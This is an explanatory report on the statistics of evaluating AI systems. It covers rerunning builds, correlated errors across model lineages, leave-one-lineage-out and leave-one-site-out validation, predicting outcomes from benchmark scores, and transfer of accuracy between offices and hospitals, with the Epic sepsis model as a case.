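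The firm should also rerun the old build instead of using its stored scores, because the judge, the tools or the hosting service may have changed since those scores were recorded. Running the old build twice shows how much of the disagreement between builds is run-to-run noise. Someone should read the 45 answers that went from right to wrong. The average loss is small, but if most of those questions concern filing deadlines, the update may still be unacceptable.

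Small losses can also build up over several updates. Five updates that each cost 2 points could all pass a 3-point test and together lower accuracy by 10 points. To catch this, the firm can compare each new build with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. (The written plan should say which changes require a new test.)

### Two checkpoints on one network

AISI has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

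Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. Given nine successes in 20 runs, a random division into two groups of ten would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time (p = 0.37). An approximate 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 60. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, about 40 runs of each checkpoint would give an 80% chance of a significant result.

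These runs therefore don't establish that the later checkpoint is better, much less that the two are equivalent. Other evidence suggests that the later checkpoint is better. It completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and the early one could not complete it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found the later checkpoint much stronger, although AISI's networks are among those benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on results from the early checkpoint.

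For a claim about attacks on other networks, the independent unit is the network. Twenty runs on "The Last Ones" are evidence from only one network, and more runs would not change that. "Cooling Tower" adds a second network. AISI does not use these simulations to estimate time horizons because it has only two of them. Neither network has active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended networks.

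### How far models share their mistakes

Shared weights, shared training data or distillation often link models from different companies. Reynolds points out that such links can make two lines of support for a claim look independent when they aren't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The first row of the table comes from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and the second from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

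| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, controlling for the other features that Kim and colleagues recorded. On HELM, being from the same company added only 2.2 points. Most of the agreement there also occurred between models from different companies, and more accurate models agreed more.

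Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took more care over agreement due to accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probability each model assigns to every answer option, so two models that make different mistakes do not count as agreeing. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would show. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

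Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Comparing only across developers excludes many pairs of related models, but not all, because a developer can distil a competitor's model.

Models from different lineages can make the same mistakes, because some wrong options are tempting and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Adding more models did not cancel out the errors, whatever their cause. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right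 on 90.5%.

These studies measure whether models miss the same questions. A claim about unseen systems depends on a slightly different kind of similarity, such as whether a prompt that helps one model also helps another. If these effects are similar within a lineage, the earlier design-effect formula applies, with lineages as the clusters. Suppose an evaluator tests a prompt on 20 models, five from each of four lineages, and the gains have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 20 models provide about as much information as six independent ones.

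### Family trees

Biologists encountered this problem when comparing species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. If one group has higher values of two traits, a plot of all 40 species can show a strong relationship between the traits even if there is none within either group. The relationship then depends on a single difference between the two groups' ancestors, and a test that counts 40 independent species greatly overstates the evidence.

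Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree. Under a simple model in which traits drift at random, a tree of 40 species gives 39 independent differences. The method requires knowing the shape of the tree and the lengths of its branches. It is hard to apply to AI models because developers often keep their models' ancestry secret, and because distillation and model merging create links between branches.

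Researchers can recover some of the family tree of models from their outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from genetics, treating short pieces of text as genes and the models' continuations as variants of those genes. It used 128 pieces of text and 32 continuations of each to measure how similarly two models respond, then built a tree from the distances. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the tree matched the documented one when the texts were mathematical. When the texts were computer code, the branches were right but the root was wrong. Chat interfaces make the method less reliable because they add text to the prompt.

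Bruckner used the one-word answers for the same purpose. For 59.5% of the 163 models, the model with the most similar answers belonged to the same documented family, compared with 18.4% by chance. Heavy further training can hide ancestry. For example, a model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 gave answers more like those of Qwen models than those of any Llama model.

Company names can also be misleading about a model's lineage. Bruckner could not distinguish a model that the company Writer sells as its own from an openly available Qwen model. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that an older Writer model gave the same wrong answer as a Google model on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Bruckner presents his finding as a statistical similarity that may have an innocent explanation. The similarity is still reason enough for an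 evaluator not to count the Writer and Qwen models as separate lineages.

Access to the weights allows stronger tests, but these can miss relationships that matter here. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separates models that inherited weights from those that were only distilled, but an evaluator should put both in the same lineage as the original model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that one method based on outputs shows whether two models are related but not which came first. This limitation matters less, because an evaluator can group models knowing only that they are related.

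### Leaving out one lineage at a time

Suppose a vendor sells a checker that flags errors in AI-written legal answers and claims that it works with any language model. The vendor has answers from 12 models in five lineages. It can test the claim as follows:

1. Assign every model to a lineage before looking at any results. Use release notes, licences and known cases of distillation.
2. Set aside one lineage and some groups of items.
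3. Build and tune the checker on the other lineages and the remaining items, including every choice of threshold.
4. Test it on the left-out lineage's answers to the items set aside, and average the results over the models in that lineage.
5. Start again from scratch for each of the other lineages.

| Lineage left out | Models | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 81% |
| B | 3 | 78% |
| C | 2 | 74% |
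| D | 1 | 80% |
| E | 1 | 52% |

The average over the 12 models is 77%, but this gives lineage A five times the weight of lineage E. The average over lineages is 73%, with a standard deviation, s, of 12 points. With L lineages, there are two intervals to consider:

average lineage: mean ± t × s/√L

one new lineage: mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/L)

For five lineages, t is 2.78. The first interval runs from 58% to 88%. The second runs from 36% to above 100%, so its upper end has no practical meaning. A customer with a new model needs the second interval, which is too wide to provide much reassurance. The vendor should report all five results, because the 52% is probably the most useful number in the table.

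Both intervals are approximate because they treat the lineages as random draws from a normally distributed population, and the lineages were not chosen at random. The five results are also not independent, because any two versions of the checker were trained on some of the same lineages. If every current lineage was trained on much the same web data, even five good results might not carry over to a model trained on something else.

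Yax and colleagues used this design to predict benchmark scores from the similarity of models' outputs. They fitted the method on all model families but one and tested it on the family left out. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. The method is useful for a first guess at an untested model's score, but it explained only about 48% of the variation between models, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

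Leaving out one model at a time is a weaker check than leaving out all of a developer's models. When AISI left single models out of its estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. So no single model determines the result, but a developer with several models in the data could still have a large influence on it.

The scoring method can also favour some lineages. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Answer keys or human graders avoid this problem, and a panel of judges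 from several lineages may reduce it.

### Few lineages and secret ancestry

With only three or four lineages, an interval for the result in a new lineage is usually too wide to be useful. If the results have a standard deviation of just 5 points, the interval extends 18 points either side of the mean with four lineages and 25 points with three. If a prompt were equally likely to help or hurt in each lineage, the results from four lineages would still all agree in direction one time in eight. It takes six lineages for unanimous results to reach the usual 5% level.

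The evaluator can still report each result and limit the claim to the lineages tested. Testing lineages that differ as much as possible in developer, training data and design helps, because a failure in any of them refutes a claim that the method works with every model. Evidence from earlier studies about how much lineages vary can narrow the interval, but the evaluator has to argue that those studies are comparable.

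If a model's ancestry isn't public, the evaluator can ask developers about shared weights and distillation, and compare model outputs to look for undisclosed links. When in doubt, it is safer to merge two lineages than to separate them, even if merging wastes some data, because a mistaken separation puts a relative of the test model in the development data and makes the result look better than it is. The evaluator can also run the analysis under both groupings and report whether the conclusion changes.

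The new model is often already available, and testing it directly is then better than predicting from other lineages. Suppose the customer has lawyers review 300 independent answers from the new model, and about 54 are wrong. If the checker catches 73% of those errors, the 95% interval for its catch rate extends about 12 points either side. With five lineages and no data from the new model, the interval extended 37 points.

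## Using test scores to predict outcomes across systems

Having lawyers review 300 answers from every product on the market is expensive, so a firm with a dozen candidates will probably start from published benchmark scores. It is then relying on the claim that systems with higher benchmark scores do better at the firm's work. This claim relates two numbers, a system's score and its success rate at the work, and each system provides only one such pair.

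### Twelve systems and 4,800 requests

Suppose 12 AI products each draft memos for 400 research requests, and lawyers accept or reject every memo. The products' acceptance rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each product also has a score on a public legal benchmark, and the correlation between scores and acceptance rates is 0.7. (A correlation of 1 would put all the products on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.)

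The usual interval for a correlation r from n independent pairs starts by converting it to another scale:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.7, z is 0.867. The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both results back into correlations.

| What the analyst counts | n | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
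| Requests | 4,800 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Systems | 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| Lineages, if the systems amount to four independent ones | 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 |

The first interval comes from a spreadsheet with one row per request, in which each product's score and acceptance rate appear 400 times. The repeats add no information about the relationship, so the second interval is the right one if the products are independent. If the products share weights or training data, they provide less information than 12 independent systems would. The third interval is a worst case, because related models usually differ somewhat. The formula is also very rough with only four pairs.

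The mistake is harder to notice when the analyst uses the individual decisions instead of the acceptance rates, because the correlation looks suitably modest. The correlation between a product's score and a single accept-or-reject decision is only about 0.09, since most of the variation is between memos from the same product. With n set to 4,800, the probability of a correlation this large arising by chance appears to be about one in a billion. With the 12 products as the units, it is about one in 90. A mixed model with a term for each product avoids the error, and so does plotting the 12 points.

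More requests help a little because they make each acceptance rate more precise. With 400 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, which slightly weakens the observed correlation. Ten times as many requests should raise the correlation from 0.70 to about 0.76, but the interval would still run from 0.33 to 0.93. The analyst would need about 41 independent systems to raise the lower end to 0.5 with a correlation of 0.7.

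Anand's study of LLM judges shows the same imbalance in real data. It has 350,000 judgments, but the precision of its estimate of the variance between systems depends on the number of systems. The interval around that variance was wider than the estimate, whereas the smallest detectable difference between two systems was known to within about 7%. Anand reports that the 42 systems in the main design are 14 models with three prompts each, so a claim about other models has at most 14 independent units.

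### Why one system cannot test the claim

A firm that tests only one product has a single point on the plot, and a line of any slope can pass through it. Because the benchmark score is the same for every request, it can't explain which requests fail, as Reynolds points out. If the product has a high score and lawyers accept 90% of its memos, the firm has good evidence about that product but none about whether a product with a lower score would have done worse.

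Other predictors vary from request to request. The length of the request, the number of statutes involved, whether the search found the leading case and whether repeated runs agree could all help predict which memos a lawyer will reject. The firm can test these predictors with one system, using requests (or client files) as the units. The results support claims about when to check that system's work more carefully, but not about which system to buy.

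Breaking the benchmark score down by subject lets the firm check whether the product writes better memos in the subjects where it scored higher. For example, it might have scored 90% on contract questions, 80% on employment questions and 65% on tax questions. But all requests in a subject share the same score, so the sample size is the number of subjects, which would be six for 4,800 requests across six subjects.

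### Whether higher scores on one test go with higher scores on another

Few studies have measured how well systems do a job, but many have compared their scores on different benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), used an approach from research on human intelligence, which has found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They looked for a general factor, a single underlying quantity that would account for much of the correlation between models' scores on different tests.

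*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a common factor across 591 models and 12 tests, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Later papers disagree about how much of the variance the factor explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 66%, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives 85%. The 591 models came from a public leaderboard and have distinct names, but open leaderboards tend to collect many modified versions of the same base models, so the number of independent lineages is probably much smaller.

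Zhu's own data come from a leaderboard of recent models, captured in July 2026. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and these came from 89 base models because some models appeared with several reasoning settings. One factor again accounted for most of the variance that the benchmarks share (74.5%).

Release date explained about half of the variation in the factor. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will rise together in a sample that spans several years. Before the analysis, Zhu predicted that adjusting for release date would reduce the factor's share by at least 15 points. The reduction was 14.9 points with configurations as the unit, which narrowly missed the prediction, and 24.1 points with base models as the unit, which met it. Zhu reported the miss as the main result, but base models are the better unit for a claim about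 models. The 14.9-point estimate was also very imprecise, with an interval that included zero.

This matters to a buyer because the candidates are usually all recent. If the relationship between score and success is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation within a narrower group of systems is:

r × u/√(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrower group divided by their standard deviation in the full group. A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.44 when the spread of scores is half as large and to 0.24 when it is a quarter as large. The relationship still holds, but it is much less useful for choosing between close competitors. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in judges' scores on three of four question sets.

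Even when scores on two tests correlate strongly, one can be a poor predictor of the other for a single model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared scores on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair) for 34 models from ten developers. The correlation was 0.72, but the 95% interval for predicting one model's science score from its coding score was ±16.2 points. A 10-point lead in coding predicted only a 5-point lead in science.

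The errors also differed by developer. Google's models averaged 5.5 points higher in science than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points lower. But Claude Opus 4.7, which was released after the data for the line had been frozen, scored 2.9 points above the line, so a buyer can't assume that Anthropic's models will always fall below it. Most of the scores were the developers' own, so differences in how they ran the tests may explain part of the variation between developers.

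### Whether the relationship lasts

Krakauer examined whether the general factor weakened as developers began training models for long chains of reasoning. He used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. For models from March 2023 to March 2024, the largest component, a weighted sum of the four scores, explained 92% of the variance. It explained 80% of the variance for the next group and 64% for models from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived.

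These groups contained eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm the last change statistically. With only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce a largest component with about 60% of the variance on average. A figure of 64% is therefore compatible with anything from a somewhat weaker general factor to none at all.

When Krakauer added the models one at a time to a single growing sample, the largest component always explained more than 90% of the variance. Reasoning models may still have changed the relationship, because the pooled sample includes old models that do badly on everything and new ones that do well on everything, and that contrast can hide a change among the new ones. Removing the time trend from a related set of 19 models and five benchmarks lowered the share from 90% to 77%, so a substantial common factor remained.

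Agreement between tests can also mislead when none of them measures the behaviour of interest. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral attitudes in people. The scores were related to one another much as theory predicts. For example, Reynolds reports a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism.

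Jung and colleagues then ranked the models by their behaviour on matched tasks and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaires. The rank correlations were negative or only weakly positive. For sexism and racism, models that behaved worse tended to get better questionnaire scores, so someone who used the questionnaires to choose a model could have picked one of the worst.

Attitude questionnaires differ from ability tests because a model can learn which answers sound acceptable without changing what it does elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't imply that coding benchmarks are equally uninformative about coding work, but it does show that sensible correlations between tests can't replace a comparison with the outcome itself.

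### Predicting one benchmark from others

Researchers have also used these relationships to predict unmeasured scores. An early example is Ruan and colleagues' (2024) work on observational scaling laws. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe it, the method summarises a model's results on a fixed set of standard benchmarks as a few measures of capability, then fits a separate formula for each harder task to predict performance from those measures. Ruan and colleagues showed that existing models could serve as data for a scaling law, but their method needs every model's results on the same standard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025), whom Zhu cites, later linked 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability.

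To test how much a single scale can predict, Zhu estimated scores on each of four economic benchmarks, including GDPval, from the other 11 benchmarks. The table shows how much of the variation in the withheld scores each of three sets of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors estimated from the other benchmarks | 81% |

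An average score is therefore a good first guess, and more detailed information improves it slightly. The improvement was almost the same with one configuration per base model, so duplicates don't explain it. But it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse.

This tested prediction on new benchmarks more than on new models, because Zhu divided the models into five ordinary folds rather than holding out whole lineages or the strongest models. The predictors also still included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu notes that withholding all four together would have been a stricter test, and that neither this test nor the factor analysis shows whether scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

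Zeng and Papailiopoulos came closer to testing new models. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the possible scores missing. Their method, BenchPress, estimates an overall level for each model and each benchmark, adjusts for two further patterns in the scores, and uses the result to predict the missing scores. When they hid known scores at random, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true values.

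They then predicted scores for 27 newer models, each time fitting the method only to models released earlier. The typical error was 9.20 points when they supplied one of the new model's scores, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

Part of that improvement comes from the calculation itself, which counted the supplied scores as predictions with no error. Suppose a model has 30 scores and BenchPress receives ten of them. The median of the 30 errors then lies between the fifth and sixth smallest errors on the 20 scores it has to predict, so most of its actual predictions have larger errors than the median. Supplying only one score affects the median much less.

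Even when models are separated by date, the method can still learn from earlier models by the same developer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed those models in a further experiment and found no clear effect on predictions. Removing models whose scores closely tracked the target model's did make predictions worse, regardless of who built them. Predictions for the newest third of models were also worse when based on the oldest third than on the middle third. These results suggest that a new developer's model may be predictable if it resembles existing ones, but that a model with an unusual pattern of strengths won't be.

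The language model GPT-5.5 had a lower median error than BenchPress, 3.50 points, when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, its error rose to 4.70. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the published scores, in which case those scores were not held out and its lower error may not reflect better prediction.

### Predicting a full score from a few questions

Other methods estimate a model's full score on a single benchmark by running only some of its questions. In the common procedure, as described in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), the evaluator uses the results of earlier models to choose an informative set of questions, then fits a regression that predicts the full score from the answers to those questions. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, the paper's version usually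 predicted full scores more accurately than other methods.

The regression works because models have tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. If nearly every model that solved a certain tax problem also solved 40 others, the evaluator doesn't need to ask all 41. But a new model might solve the tax problem because its developer trained it on similar ones, and still fail the other 40. The regression can also underestimate a new model that is much better than all the earlier ones, because the common methods pull uncertain predictions towards the average of the models they learned from.

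Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a study by Zhang and others (2025), which found such predictions reliable only when the new model performs much like the ones used for fitting. Bowyer and colleagues report that their method of choosing questions does poorly when there are very few earlier models.

Earlier prediction methods also need results for each question from reference models that all answered the same questions, as *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out. Published scorecards that give only averages are not enough. Scales++, another method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe, avoids this data requirement by choosing questions according to the mental abilities they test. It reportedly cut costs 18-fold with an average error of 2.9%.

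For AI agents, which use tools and may work on one task for a long time, *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) also selects tasks without using other agents' results. One method sorts tasks into categories by features such as type and length, then takes tasks from each category in turn. With 20% of the tasks, it had the lowest typical error on five of ten benchmarks. In one example, running 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified reduced the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a result within 0.8 points of the full score.

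One example is weak evidence, because a random sample of 100 tasks, with a standard error of about 4 points, would come that close about one time in six. The results across the ten benchmarks are stronger evidence, although no method was best on all of them.

Asgari and colleagues also found that the best tasks for estimating a score were not the best for finding faults. The agent failed 53.0% of the tasks that a language model selected as hardest, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. A developer looking for things to fix would want the harder tasks, but a plain average of the results on them would badly understate the agent's overall success rate.

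### When a prediction is good enough

Predicted scores are easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm. A developer may want to compare dozens of checkpoints during training, and running every benchmark on each would delay the work. In the experiment with randomly hidden scores, BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least 5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a second model to estimate which predictions to trust. For the fifth of predictions it rated most trustworthy, the median error was 1.83 points.

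A decision to buy or release a system needs more care, especially if the system is stronger than earlier ones or comes from a new lineage. The evaluator can use a random sample of questions to correct the prediction. Suppose a regression predicts that a new model will get 78% of the 1,000 legal questions right. The evaluator runs the model on 50 of them, chosen at random, for which the regression predicted an average of 76%. The model gets 84% right, so the evaluator adds the 8-point difference to 78% and estimates a score of 86% on the full set.

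Random sampling makes this correction unbiased even if the regression consistently underestimates how well new models perform. If the regression adds no useful information, the standard error is about 5 points, the same as with the 50 questions alone. The standard error shrinks as the regression gets better at predicting individual questions. The result is still an estimate of the model's benchmark score. To learn whether that score predicts the acceptance of legal memos, the firm needs the benchmark score and the memo acceptance rate for many independent systems.

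## Transfer to another organisation

Suppose the firm buys one of the products and tests it at its first office. The model drafts each memo and a lawyer reviews it. A senior lawyer then checks a random sample of the finished memos and finds an error in 1.6% of them. The second office installs the same build and expects the same error rate.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests (10% of drafts contain an error) | 80% | 50% |
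| Complex requests (40% of drafts contain an error) | 20% | 50% |
| All drafts with an error | 16% | 25% |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10% | 40% |
| Finished memos with an error | 1.6% | 10% |

The model drafts each kind of memo equally well at both offices, but the second office has six times the error rate because its clients send more complex requests and its lawyers have less time to review each memo. Another thousand memos from the first office would make the 1.6% estimate more precise but would not reveal either difference.

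### What changes while the model stays the same

Offices can differ in other ways too. If the second office subscribes to a smaller legal database, the same search will miss cases that it would have found at the first office. Its reviewers may be less experienced, or their bonuses may depend on speed. The second office may also count a missing authority as an error, while the first counts only false citations.

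Medicine has good measurements of such differences. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, where 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. In another example, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on 52. Even for something as simple as whether a patient used hormonal therapy, the share recorded as users ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician asked, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted.

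The share of AI errors that reviewers catch also varies between organisations. Reynolds cites research showing that it depends on how common the errors are, on reviewers' workload and incentives, and on the information that comes with each output. A catch rate measured in one office is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

To support a claim about other offices, an evaluator has to run the complete task and review procedure at several of them, with each office's own requests, database, staff and deadlines. The evaluator should use the same definition of an error at every office or record results under each definition. The evaluator can still sample requests within each office by an inclusion rule, but the independent unit for this claim is the office.

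### The prediction interval for a new site

Suppose five offices each run a trial that compares memos written with and without the assistant. The outcome is the gain, in percentage points, in the share of memos that a senior lawyer accepts. A random-effects model describes the results as:

observed gain at a site = average gain + that site's deviation + sampling error

The deviations have a standard deviation of τ (tau), which measures how much the true gains differ between sites. A simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed gains minus their average sampling variance. If the five gains have a variance of 45 and each has a standard error of 3 points, then τ² = 45 − 9 = 36, so τ is 6 points. The average gain has a standard error, SE, of √(45/5), or 3 points.

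If the average gain is 10 points and k is the number of sites, the two intervals are:

average site: mean ± 1.96 × SE

one new site: mean ± t(k−2) × √(τ² + SE²)

The first interval runs from about 4 to 16. The second, called a prediction interval, uses t(k−2), the multiplier from Student's t distribution with k−2 degrees of freedom. For five sites the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval is 10 ± 3.18 × √(36 + 9), or about −11 to 31. The assistant very probably helps on average, but under this model a new office still has about a one-in-nine chance of doing worse with it.

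This refines the earlier interval for a new lineage, which counted sampling error as part of the spread between lineages. Using k−2 is a convention, and k−1 would give −9 to 29.

| Design | Interval for the average site | Interval for one new site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 offices | 4 to 16 | −11 to 31 |
| 5 offices, ten times as many requests at each | 5 to 15 | −11 to 31 |
| 10 offices | 6 to 14 | −5 to 25 |
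| 20 offices | 7 to 13 | −3 to 23 |
| Unlimited offices | 10 | −2 to 22 |

Testing ten times as many requests at the same five offices hardly changes the prediction interval. Testing more offices narrows it, but no further than the interval in the last row, because the offices themselves differ. To narrow it further, the evaluator has to find out why they differ. For instance, if the assistant helps less where reviewers are overloaded, a model that includes workload could give a narrower prediction interval for each new office. Estimating that relationship requires many more than five offices.

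The formula makes the same assumptions as the interval for a new lineage. It also needs a reasonable estimate of τ, which is hard to get from only a few sites. With three sites the multiplier is 12.7, and with two the formula is undefined. In a small study, the estimate of τ can also be zero by chance, which makes the prediction interval much too narrow.

A new office can combine the prediction with a trial of its own. Suppose its trial shows a loss of 2 points with a standard error of 5, which is a variance of 25, while the prediction from the five trials elsewhere has a variance of 45. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the local trial 64% of the weight, more than the other five trials together. The combined estimate is a 2-point gain, with an approximate interval from −6 to 10.

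### What happened when hospitals tested the same model

Such tests have been run longest on medical prediction models, most of which are much simpler than language models. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

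*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The network scored 0.931 on other patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

The 0.931 was misleading because it pooled patients from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. Networks could recognise the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805 when tested only on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 when tested only on NIH patients, no better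 than in Indiana.

Accuracy fell when networks trained at a single hospital were tested at the other, from 0.802 to 0.717 in one direction and from 0.750 to 0.695 in the reverse. Their losses in Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, so the Indiana test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

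The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to alert hospital staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

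Part of this gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded alarms that came after a clinician had acted. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The hospital and the definition both differed between the two analyses, so comparing them can't show how much of the fall was due to each.

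Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled later tests of Epic's models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The 11 results for the sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with an average of 0.65 and a confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.70. Applying the prediction formula to those results gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.80 for another hospital, so the model could be anywhere from useless to as good as Epic claimed. Even this range may be too narrow, because nine of the results came from one network of hospitals and the other two from Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests.

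Some models did worse at other organisations, but Epic's index of patient deterioration averaged 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own. Its results still ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals of a single organisation, Yale New Haven. An evaluator who treats a whole company as one site would miss such differences.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. The third column of the table shows the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

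| Health system | AUC | Threshold for catching 60% | Average threshold at the other three | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 34 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 26 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 27 | 20% |

The confidence interval for each AUC extends only about 0.01 either side, so the differences between health systems are much larger than chance would produce. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department and worse where every hospital was a specialist referral centre. Blood tests also mattered, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is missing, and this excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% in Michigan.

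All four health systems had first retrained the model on their own records, so the spread includes differences between four builds as well as between sites. The second model beat the first at all four sites. This suggests that a comparison between two models may transfer better than the accuracy of either one, but four sites are too few to be sure.

### Leaving out one site at a time

In leave-one-site-out validation, engineers tune a prompt, a threshold or a review checklist on all sites but one, then test it on the remaining site. They repeat this for each site, just as they would when leaving out one lineage at a time. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this design, which they call internal–external cross-validation, for medical models.

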